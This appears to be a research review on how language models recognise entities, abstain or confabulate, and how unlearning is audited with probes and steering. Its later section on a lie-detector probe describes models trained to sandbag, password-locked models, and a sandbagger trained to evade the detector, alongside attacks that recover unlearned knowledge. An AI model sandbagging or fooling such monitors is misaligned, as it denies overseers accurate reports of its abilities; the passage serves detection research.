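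Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, complete sentences about each one. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess an attribute correctly, or know an entity but miss the few attributes tested.

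They then recorded the activations at the last token of each name, passed them through a sparse autoencoder, and counted how often each latent was active. The separation score of latent j in layer l is

$$s_{l,j}=f^{\text{known}}_{l,j}-f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j}$$

where f is the share of known or unknown names on which the latent is active. Suppose a latent is active on 90 of 100 known names and 5 of 100 unknown ones. Its score is 0.85, which makes it a candidate "known" latent. Another that is active on 10 known names and 70 unknown ones scores −0.60 and is a candidate "unknown" latent.

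A high score could still come from a latent that recognises only films. Ferrando and colleagues therefore computed the score separately for each type of entity and ranked every latent by its lowest score. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top-ranked latents are the recognition latents, and the best of them are in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men". They also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" latents were more active on these titles, and the "known" latents were less active.

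To see whether the latents influence answers, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a latent's direction to the activations at the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's question. Without steering, the model declined only some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. The "known" direction had a smaller effect overall, but it made the model invent an answer to a question it normally declined, about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

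The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the latents existed before chat training taught the model to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training used these latents.

Steering also affected recall. Some parts of the attention step fetch attributes from the name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced that attention even for names the model knew. An "unknown" mark could therefore keep a model from reaching a fact its weights still hold. This would be suppression even if the model then abstained.

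Steering had a weaker effect on Gemma's reports about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering only slightly shifted the balance between "yes" and "no".

### Steering a latent compared with normal use

The vector that Ferrando and colleagues added was about twice as long as the activation vector it changed. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, object that so large a push may bring in computations that the model doesn't ordinarily use. They tested the same two latents at values that occur on normal questions. In one test, they took a question about a known entity and a matching question about an unknown one, copied the latent's value from the second into the first, and measured how much of the usual difference in abstention came with it:

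$$\rho_{\text{install}}=\frac{A_{\text{copied}}-A_{\text{known}}}{A_{\text{unknown}}-A_{\text{known}}}$$

Here A is the abstention rate. If a model abstains on 10% of known questions and 60% of unknown ones, and copying the value raises its abstention rate on known questions to 15%, the result is (15 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.1.

Copying either latent transferred only a small fraction of the difference. Abstention rose substantially only when Che and Li pushed the "unknown" latent beyond its natural range. Their tests detected an effect at natural values for a separate direction linked to refusing instructions, so the weak result isn't simply a failure of the method.

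They also tried a cruder signal, the difference between the average activations on known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this signal into questions about known entities strongly increased abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown entities changed little. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Several components probably represent whether an entity is known, and no single latent accounts for all of them.

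*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that separates invented entities from real ones without error. The same direction lowers the scores of refusal words, which pushes the model towards fabrication. When the model was asked for the capital of "Norlandia", an intermediate readout put about 99% of the probability on "Nor", the first piece of the invented name. Other parts of the activation, mainly ones that copy the name, were roughly ten times as large as the detection signal.

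Recognition latents are therefore good evidence of whether a model treats a name as familiar, but much weaker evidence of what it will say.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to abstain. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features. The model tends to abstain by default because these features become active on almost any question a user asks the chat model, and they are strengthened by "unknown name" features, which names in general tend to activate.

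A question about Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which lets the model answer "basketball". When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty.

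Turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, and the researchers generally had to push features far beyond their normal activity to see an effect, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model abstained. An unlearned model could make a similar error if it loses the facts about a person but still recognises the name.

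### Qwen3-1.7B answers by default

Other models start from the opposite position. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a set of 784 questions called ConfabQA and put it to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier tests often compared easy questions with questions about events after the training cutoff, so a classifier that seemed to detect ignorance might only have been detecting recent dates. ConfabQA adds obscure questions about earlier events, whose answers were probably in the training data but which the model often gets wrong. One asks who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. (It was Rod Steiger, but Qwen confidently named someone else.)

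| Type of question | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| All | 235 | 147 | 402 |

The model failed on 156 questions about events before the cutoff and did not refuse any of them. Nearly all of its refusals begin with a reference to its knowledge cutoff, and nearly every post-cutoff question includes a year. Kazei concludes that the date triggers the refusal and that a lack of knowledge alone does not.

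A probe that predicts refusals might therefore be detecting only the year in the question. To control for this, Kazei trained four classifiers without access to the model's activations. The first used the words of the question. The second used numerical features of the text, the third added the subject area, and the fourth added the question's category (well known, obscure or post-cutoff). The probe's margin is its accuracy minus the accuracy of the best of these classifiers. One probe distinguished pre-cutoff from post-cutoff questions with 98.2% accuracy, but text features alone reached 95.2%, so only 3 points could come from the activations.

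The activations before the first word of the answer carry information about whether the model will refuse, beyond what can be predicted from the question. They distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers 7.4 points better than the question alone did, and 9.6 points better when only post-cutoff questions were counted. For distinguishing correct answers from the rest, the margin was 2.4 points, which is within the noise. Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features and found several linked to refusing but none that marked a confabulation. The autoencoder accounted for only about half the variation in the activations, so such a marker could exist in the part it didn't capture.

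Steering gave similar results. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed the activations in the refusal direction just before the answer began. At a moderate strength, 97% of the answers opened with a typical refusal word, but only 30% were refusals, and in the rest the model answered anyway. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction on questions that Qwen had refused mostly produced wrong answers.

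The default varies widely between models of similar size and accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B refused 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 147 of 393 for Qwen, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between. The gap also appears without the cue of a recent date. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Llama refused 62.9% of the time and Qwen 1.7%. Kazei suggests that later training is the cause, since Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently but wrongly. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognise, found a similar divide between models that often answered "unknown" and models that always wrote a confident biography.

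Kazei places Gemma 2 with Claude 3.5 Haiku among the models that abstain by default. Ferrando and colleagues' results do not establish this for Gemma, because their unsteered Gemma declined only some of the questions about unknown entities. Kazei also tested only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters. In addition, 107 of the post-cutoff questions have answers that date from before the stated cutoff.

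### Recognition latents after unlearning

Yamashita and colleagues looked for recognition latents in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Gemma-2-9B Instruct, using names from Wikipedia as known and TOFU's fictional authors as unknown. They trained the models to forget 20 real people, then counted how often the five strongest "known" and "unknown" latents in each layer were active on those people's names. After gradient ascent, the "known" latents were active somewhat less often, but the "unknown" latents were not active more often, so by this measure gradient ascent did not mark the names as unknown.

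They plot these frequencies across the layers but do not give a table of values. In the text, they describe the results for gradient ascent on Llama and extend the conclusion to suppression-based methods in general, which they say include NPO. They also plot curves for NPO and RMU but do not describe the findings for either method separately.

A second measurement supports this. It converts the activation at the end of a person's name into its 50 most likely tokens and calculates the share that are words associated with that person. Gradient ascent barely changed this share, so the models still linked the name to its old associations even though the "known" latents were less active.

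Yamashita and colleagues trained the models until they gave no correct answers about the person, up to a limit of 200 rounds, and then took both measurements. That much gradient ascent usually damages a model in general, so some of the drop in the "known" latents may reflect damage. The autoencoder may also fit the altered activations less well.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that doesn't require autoencoders. It takes a question about a named subject, replaces the name with an anonymous description, and subtracts the second question's activations from the first's. The difference should isolate the name's contribution. Across ten models, these differences pointed in similar directions for questions about Harry Potter but in scattered directions for questions about the fictitious writers in TOFU. On a scale of scatter from 0 to 1, the two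 sets of questions differed by an average of 0.69.

This contrast may exaggerate the effect of ignorance. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, whereas 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five unrelated authors, whose directions would differ even in a model that knew them all. Peleg and colleagues also measured scatter after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and a related preference method. The more the differences scattered, the less knowledge came back when they put related examples in the prompt, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. The relationship took a different form for other attacks, so scatter is not a general sign that a model has forgotten.

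### Training a name to look unknown

Yamashita and colleagues' own method, sparse-autoencoder-guided unlearning, trains the recognition latents directly. It takes every latent with a separation score above 0.4 as "known" and every one below −0.4 as "unknown". For the name e of the person to forget, the loss at layer l is

$$\mathcal{L}_l(e)=\sum_{j\in \text{known}}\max(z_j+c,\,0)+\sum_{j\in \text{unknown}}\max(-z_j+c,\,0)$$

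where $z_j$ is the latent's value before the autoencoder sets weak values to zero, and c is 1. A "known" latent with a value of 3 adds 4 to the loss and stops adding anything once it falls to −1. An "unknown" latent at −2 adds 3 and stops once it rises to 1. The loss therefore has a floor, unlike that of gradient ascent. Training reads nothing but the person's name and works on one randomly chosen layer at a time.

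They tested the method on 100 people from RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about real, well-known people. It uses fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions, and adversarial prompts such as role-play or switching languages. The score is the percentage of answers that contain the correct fact, so lower is better. They ran each older method on three kinds of training text, and the table gives the version of each with the lowest overall score.

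| Method | Llama, all prompts | Llama, adversarial | Gemma, all prompts | Gemma, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.1% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 78.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5% | 58.6% | 71.6% | 65.3% |
| NPO | 69.3% | 72.9% | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| RMU | 56.9% | 64.5% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Yamashita and colleagues' method | 46.8% | 56.3% | 57.1% | 62.6% |

Knowledge of other people stayed within about two points of the original in every row, because training was stopped before that knowledge fell by more than 10%. Under that limit, the paper's method makes the model forget the most, but roughly half of the facts are still available. On adversarial prompts, it beats gradient ascent by only two or three points.

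In the internal measurements, the method lowered the "known" latents and raised the "unknown" ones, as its loss was designed to do. Because training directly targeted latents of this kind, these changes show that the optimisation worked but are weak evidence of forgetting. The drop in associated words at the person's name, mostly in the middle and later layers, is better evidence because the loss has no term for those words. But these measurements come from the more heavily trained models, so they do not show the state of the latents in the models that scored 46.8% and 57.1%.

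The RWKU score measures only whether a model answers correctly, so it cannot show whether a model whose "unknown" latents have become more active is more likely to say that it doesn't know.

LUNAR, the method of *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), aims at abstention more directly. As *TULIP* (2026) sets out the calculation, it averages a layer's output over prompts that the model already declines, subtracts the average over the forget set, and trains the model to shift its forget-set activations by the difference:

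$$r_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{ref}}[a_\ell(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}[a_\ell(x)]$$

The prompts in $D_{ref}$ may be harmful requests or questions about fictitious entities. For knowledge from pretraining, both kinds worked equally well in teaching the model to abstain. This makes it doubtful that the method depends on marking anything as unknown, because declining a harmful request does not indicate ignorance.

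### Removing the signature of one subject

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, work only on the "known" side. Their method, ERUF, averages the activations on prompts about one person and on prompts about other people, and takes the difference as that person's signature. A small added component then shrinks the part of an activation that lies along the signature whenever that part is unusually large. Finally, they train a small set of extra weights so that the model favors the answers it gives with the component in place over its original factual ones. They can then remove the component.

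Mahmood and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with prompts designed to recover the removed knowledge, including aliases, descriptions without the name, other languages and conversations over several turns. ERUF reduced the recovery rate from 63.89% to 20.15%. Of the four other methods they compared, the best left 54.41%, and LUNAR's 70.22% was higher than the rate before unlearning. They note that nobody had tuned these other methods to resist such prompts. The study also doesn't include a model that was never trained on the removed knowledge, so it can't show how much of the remaining 20% a model could get from clues in the prompts.

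Mahmood and colleagues use two measures to test whether a model has merely stopped saying a person's name. The first is the share of answers that contain the name, and the second, EL10, is the probability of words associated with the person over the first ten steps of the answer, divided by their probability before unlearning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the name appeared in 1.1% of answers and EL10 was 0.05. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the name never appeared, but EL10 was 3.06, so the associated words had become about three times as likely as before. EL10 reached 11.03 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.19 on a DeepSeek model of the same size. Mahmood and colleagues call this pattern obfuscation.

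The ERUF paper uses EL10 as a stand-in for internal activation, but EL10 measures output probabilities. ERUF's training penalises the original factual answers and the name itself, so it directly lowers some of those probabilities. The recovery test is stronger evidence, and the paper presents the result as a weakening of the representation, without claiming irreversible deletion. ERUF does not train the model to mark the removed knowledge as unknown, and neither measure distinguishes abstention from confabulation.

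### Whether the default decides what an unlearned model says

These findings suggest why unlearned models give a mixture of answers. If unlearning weakens the "known" mark without strengthening the "unknown" one, the model may fall back on its default behavior, so a model that normally answers would confabulate and one that normally declines would abstain.

Two parts of this explanation have been measured. Yamashita and colleagues found that the "known" latents were less active after gradient ascent, while the "unknown" ones were no more active, and Kazei measured very different refusal rates in models of similar accuracy. The link between these findings is conjecture, because none of these studies recorded both the recognition latents and the type of answer in the same unlearned models.

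Some earlier results fit the explanation but don't test it. Zephyr-7B almost never abstained on hazardous biology before or after RMU, but nobody has measured its recognition latents. The TOFU reference model, fine-tuned only on confident answers, mostly confabulated about authors it had not been trained on. This shows that a default can strongly shape a model's answers when it lacks the knowledge, though its "unknown" latents may well have been active. ReVa rarely produced refusals unless RMU had first disrupted the old features, as expected if familiarity signals normally suppress refusals.

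In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "unknown name" features are active unless something inhibits them, so suppressing the "known" features should make them more active, but Yamashita and colleagues saw no such increase in Llama or Gemma. Either the latents in those models do not inhibit each other in this way, or gradient ascent left enough of the "known" signal to keep inhibiting the "unknown" latents. In the second case, even a model that abstains by default might confabulate about a person it had unlearned, as Claude did about Karpathy's paper.

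A model's default also depends on the question. Qwen refused more than a third of the post-cutoff questions it failed on and none of the earlier ones. A question about a novelist the model has unlearned usually contains no recent date, so it is more like the earlier questions, which suggests the model would confabulate. The explanation doesn't account for gibberish, which suggests damage to the process of writing an answer. If recognition latents have as little influence at natural values as Che and Li found, a change in them may barely affect how often the model abstains.

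Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B would make a good test because their defaults are very different. Researchers could make both models forget the same people with the same method, then record the latents and classify the answers. Names that neither model learned would serve as a comparison. If the default determines the response, Llama should mostly abstain and Qwen should mostly confabulate wherever both marks are low. Similar answers from the two models would be evidence against this explanation.

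## Reading residual knowledge from a model's activations

To test whether an unlearned model still encodes a particular fact, such as the name of Harry Potter's owl, researchers train a probe to read that fact from the model's activations. A recognition latent can show that the model recognizes Harry Potter, but not whether it still encodes the owl's name.

In an early example, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to make 1,239 trivia questions about the series and paired each right answer with a wrong one. There were easy wrong answers and hard ones, which were more plausible and closer to the books. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer of the unlearned model and of the original, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to pick the right answer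 from the activations at the last token.

The probes were equally accurate for both models on the easy questions and somewhat less accurate for the unlearned model on the hard ones. In both cases they were more accurate than the original model's own answers.

The unlearned model could also use much of this knowledge. It did better than the original on short-answer questions and only slightly worse at choosing between two answers. Unlearning had therefore suppressed the knowledge without removing it, and the probes mostly confirmed what suitable questions could already elicit. The probes may have detected more than knowledge of the books. A model that had never seen the books might also represent the easy wrong answers as implausible, and the study has no such model for comparison. The probes' equal accuracy on the two models shows only that unlearning barely changed whatever they detected.

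A test of code models has the same weakness. These models memorise how to call library functions, including deprecated ones that programmers should no longer use. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) introduces CodeUnlearn-Bench, which has six kinds of test, ranging from direct prompts to probes at every layer. It covers four methods of unlearning the deprecated calls, including gradient ascent with a retain loss, in models with about 7 billion parameters. After each method, linear probes separated deprecated calls from current ones as well as they did in the original model. But the two kinds of call are spelled differently, so a probe may be able to separate them by spelling alone. The models also wrote the deprecated calls again after a little further training, which is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained.

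Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, designed a control for this problem. They wanted to know whether a model's activations mark a text as memorised. They paired memorised passages, such as the opening of a well-known software licence, with paraphrases that the model had not memorised. They trained a probe on several pairs and tested it on a pair it had not seen, so it could not succeed by learning particular words. They then trained a second probe to separate two paraphrases of the same passage, neither of them memorised. On Mistral-7B, this second probe was right about 80% of the time in the middle layers, which shows how much a probe can achieve from differences in wording. The difference between the two accuracies at layer d is their measure:

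$$g_d=\text{accuracy}_{\text{memorised vs paraphrase}}(d)-\text{accuracy}_{\text{paraphrase vs paraphrase}}(d)$$

Averaged over the layers, the memorisation signal was 0.35 for the small model Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B. Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and refusal tuning drastically changed Pythia's outputs but left the signal in place.

Even with this control, an untrained model shows an unexplained gap. In a version of the test with fewer passages, the average gap was 0.32 for the trained Pythia-70M and 0.19 for a copy with random weights. The random copy's gap was largest in the first layer and vanished by the last, while the trained model's peaked in the middle. The signal also has little to do with reciting the text. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the activations at one layer, the gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited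 the passages almost as well as before.

### Measuring residual knowledge in bits

A probe's accuracy on the unlearned model alone does not show how much knowledge unlearning removed. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the model's activations before and after unlearning. Their probes predict a label Y, which is 1 for texts in the forget set and 0 for all others. Mutual information, I(Y;B), is the number of bits of information that activations B provide about Y. If half of the texts belong to the forget set, activations that fully determine Y provide 1 bit.

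Let B stand for the original model's activations and U for the unlearned model's. Partial information decomposition splits what they reveal into parts:

$$I(Y;B)=I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}+I_{\cap},\qquad I(Y;U)=I^{U}_{\text{uniq}}+I_{\cap}$$

Goel and colleagues use "unlearned knowledge" for the unique part $I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$, which is available only from the original model, and "residual knowledge" for the shared part $I_{\cap}$, which is available from either model. A further part, synergy, is available only from both sets of activations together. For example, if the original model's activations give 0.8 bits about the label and the unlearned model's give 0.3 bits, all of which the original's also give, then 0.3 bits are residual and 0.5 bits have been unlearned.

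Goel and colleagues estimate the shared part by training a logistic-regression probe on each model's last hidden layer and penalising the two probes for disagreeing. The better the probes predict the label while agreeing, the more information the two models share. The estimate is a lower bound, because simple probes can miss information that more complex ones would find.

The table gives their results on TOFU for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The last column adds the first two.

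| Method | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A model retrained without the forget set had only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge. The methods ranked in the same order on a Gemma and a Qwen model.

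The first equation implies that the two columns should add up to I(Y;B), which depends only on the original model and so should be the same in every row. But the sum rises from 0.63 to 0.89, so the absolute numbers are unreliable, even if the order is right. The result for the retrained model is also surprising. It was trained on the retained authors and not the forgotten ones, and the two groups have different names, so a probe should have been able to tell them apart.

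Goel and colleagues then tested whether residual knowledge predicts how easily an attacker can reconstruct the forgotten material. One attack fine-tuned the unlearned model on a few harmless texts, and the other removed from its activations a direction linked to refusal. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of the fine-tuning attack at 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, and with that of the other attack at 0.45 to 0.56. Min-K%++, a test that uses output probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data, correlated less strongly in every case. The comparison pools several unlearning methods, so part of the correlation may reflect other differences between them.

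They also turn the two probes into a filter. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the probes on the original and unlearned models give to "forget set", the risk score of a question is

$$\text{risk}=\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|)$$

A question about the fictional author Xin Lee Williams had probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85, giving a score of 0.885 × 0.93, or 0.82. A question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.17, giving a score of 0.12. The RMU model's forget quality rose from 0.72 to 0.83 when the system declined to answer high-risk questions. However, the score shows only that a question can still be recognized from the activations as one about forgotten material, not that the model still has the answer.

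### Unlearning and obfuscation

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, ask whether a method removes a fact or buries it under false ones. They also call their approach probing, but they mean carefully chosen test questions and do not read activations. For them, a model has unlearned a fact F if it is about as uncertain as a model trained without it:

$$H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;D)\approx H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;D\setminus F)$$

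Here H is entropy, X is a person, R is a relation such as "born in", Y is the answer, and D is the training data. Obfuscation instead trains the model on false answers. The model then spreads its probability over a few wrong answers and remains too certain. The true answer may come back when a question rules out the false ones.

Their example of obfuscation is WHP+, a later form of answer substitution that trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name put in. After this training, a Llama-3.1-8B model said that Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Italian writer, was born in New York City. Their own method, DF-MCQ, has the model write 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about the person and trains it to give every option the same probability:

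$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i}D_{KL}\!\left[P_\theta(c\mid X_i)\,\Vert\,\hat P(c\mid X_i)\right]+\sum_{j}D_{KL}\!\left[P_\theta(c\mid X_j)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{orig}}(c\mid X_j)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For questions about the person to be forgotten, the first sum compares the model's probabilities for the option letters c with a flat distribution. For questions about other people, the second sum compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model. The method does not require the correct answers.

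| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refuses open questions | Accuracy on five options | Entropy over the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74.3% | 0.18 |
| WHP+ | 9.2% | 36.7% | 1.10 |
| DF-MCQ | 92.7% | 18.9% | 1.61 |

With five options, chance accuracy is 20% and the maximum entropy is 1.61. The DF-MCQ model reaches that maximum because its loss function rewards it, so the entropy is evidence of little beyond successful training. The model was trained only on option letters, yet it replied that it could find no information on Varchi, which seems more informative. However, Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused in this way, and Qwen2.5-7B needed more trainable weights before it did. The contrast between Llama and Qwen models in Kazei's tests suggests that training on flat probabilities may lead some models to fall back on abstaining by default.

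Yes-or-no questions, with the model forced to choose, give a hint that something remained. The DF-MCQ model said yes to 78% of true statements about the forgotten people and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. There were only 23 true statements, so the difference could be chance. It could also come from clues in the names, since even a model that had never heard of Varchi might guess that he was born in Italy. For the same reason, maximum entropy is not quite the right target under Sun and colleagues' own definition. (WHP+ fails this test in another way, because it makes the model say yes to every statement about the person.)

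### Probe of Internal Recognition

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a method called Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), which is meant to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that lacks it. PIR adapts the Concealed Information Test from criminal investigations, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one. PIR tests whether a model's internal response to the correct option in a multiple-choice question is stronger than its response to the other options.

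The first step is to find the direction in which right answers differ from wrong ones. Let $x_{q,j}$ be the activation at the last token of option j in question q, c(q) the correct option, and $k_q$ the number of options. Over a set K of questions that the model is known to answer correctly, the contrast direction is

$$w=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\left(x_{q,c(q)}-\frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j\neq c(q)}x_{q,j}\right)$$

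For a new question, each option gets a score $r_j=\langle x_{q,j},w\rangle$, which measures how far its activation points in that direction. The option with the highest score is the one that PIR takes the model to recognise. The divergence score D then compares it with the option $\hat y$ that the model actually chose:

$$D=\max_j r_j-r_{\hat y}$$

For this last score, Dingeto fits the direction on the original model, before anyone trained it to hide or forget anything.

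As an illustration, suppose that activations had only two numbers. In one known question the right option has the activation (3, 1), and the three wrong ones have (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), which average to (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0). If the other known questions give the same result on average, w is (2, 0), and an option's score is twice its first number. A new question asks for Carmen Montenegro's genre:

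| Option | Activation | Score | Score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Romance | (0.1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B. Historical fiction | (0.7, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| C. Crime | (0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D. Poetry | (−0.1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.1 |

B has the highest score, so the divergence is 0 if the model answers B. If it answers A, the divergence is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, which suggests that the model is hiding the answer. After unlearning, C has the highest score by only a small margin, and if the model answers A, the divergence is 0.1.

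Dingeto reports recognition as the share of questions on which the highest-scoring option is correct, balanced across the options. The baseline is the same share on questions the model did not reliably know to begin with. It is usually around 0.3, somewhat above chance (0.25). In eight models that had been told to answer wrongly, recognition was between 0.70 and 0.87.

The harder cases are models whose training makes them hide answers. Dingeto trained Gemma-2-9B to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, unless the prompt contains a trigger. Recognition on the hidden answers was 0.85. Other researchers made two further versions of Gemma-2-9B. One gives its real answers only after a password, and its recognition was 0.93. The other was trained by circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of chosen material, and its recognition was 0.90. A suitable prompt recovers the answers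 from all three models, so the models are withholding them. PIR was less successful with a fourth model, which Dingeto trained to imitate a weaker one. Its recognition on the hidden answers was 0.63.

After unlearning, recognition fell much further:

| Model and method | Before | After | 95% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30–0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.31–0.41 |
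| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.33–0.44 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.44–0.58 |

The baseline for questions whose answers the models had never learned was 0.35 for both Gemma and Qwen, so PIR could barely distinguish those answers from forgotten ones in these two models. In Zephyr the drop was only partial, and about half of the answers could still be read.

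Dingeto calls these cases erasure, by which he means that prompts, passwords and triggers fail to bring the knowledge back, and accepts that further training might restore it. That definition covers both inaccessible and removed knowledge. The baseline is a loose substitute for a never-trained reference, because it comes from questions that the model failed in at least one ordering of the answer options, and the model may have partly known some of them.

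Recognition can also fall for knowledge that nobody tried to remove. When Dingeto used RMU to unlearn only cybersecurity, recognition there fell to 0.34, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Dingeto correctly describes these two subjects as still readable, but a drop of about 25 points is a large side effect. The Qwen and Zephyr models, from other researchers, had also lost more knowledge than intended. The clearest result therefore comes from a single RMU run, and several of the models that hide answers also come from single runs.

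The divergence score is useful for flagging individual questions but far from perfect. Dingeto measured how often a hidden answer scores higher than an unknown one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.72 for the triggered sandbagger, 0.89 for the password-locked model and 0.85 for the circuit-broken one. A detector that used only output probabilities did about as well on the circuit-broken model (0.86), and combining the two methods beat either alone on both models from other researchers.

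There is some evidence that the model uses the direction PIR reads. Adding it to the activations at a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

The most serious limit is that training can defeat the method. Dingeto trained another sandbagger with an extra penalty on the recognition signal. With its trigger, this model still answered 71% of questions correctly, so it still had the knowledge. Without the trigger, recognition was 0.34, against a baseline of 0.31. A stronger linear probe and a nonlinear probe that read several layers at once did no better.

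### Why some probes find knowledge where others do not

These studies seem to disagree most about RMU. PIR and Li and colleagues' linear probe found little or nothing after RMU, and it left the least residual knowledge in Goel and colleagues' audit. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, which combined prompts, output probabilities and probes, also counts RMU among the robust methods. But Rupa and Andy's memorisation signal survived RMU, as did much of the answer text in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026).

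Part of the explanation is that the probes test for different things. Rupa and Andy's probe tests whether the model has memorised a text, Goel and colleagues' probes test whether a text belongs to the forget set, and PIR tests which of a few options is right. A model's activations might still show that it memorised a passage after it has lost the ability to answer questions about it. Reisizadeh and colleagues try to extract the answer in words from the activations. They note that an unlearning method can pass a multiple-choice probe just by disrupting the order of four options.

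One method attaches a copy of the last part of the model, which turns activations into words, to an earlier layer. This decoder is trained on 80% of the forget-set questions and answers and tested on the rest. In one example, an NPO model gave 2004 as the year of a party held for Elton John, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. On WMDP-Bio, RMU had a lower multiple-choice score than NPO but leaked considerably more through the trained decoders.

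Such a decoder has far more supervision than PIR, which used only ten known questions to find a direction that worked 82% of the time. More supervision helps a probe read information in unusual forms, but it also gives the probe more chances to learn the answers from its own training. TOFU's forget set here has 400 questions about only 20 authors. If questions about the same author appear in both the training and test sets, the decoder can learn the author's country or genre in training and reuse it in the test. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their unlearned models with the original one. The same decoder, trained on a reference model that never learned the forget set, would show how much of the recovered text comes from the decoder itself.

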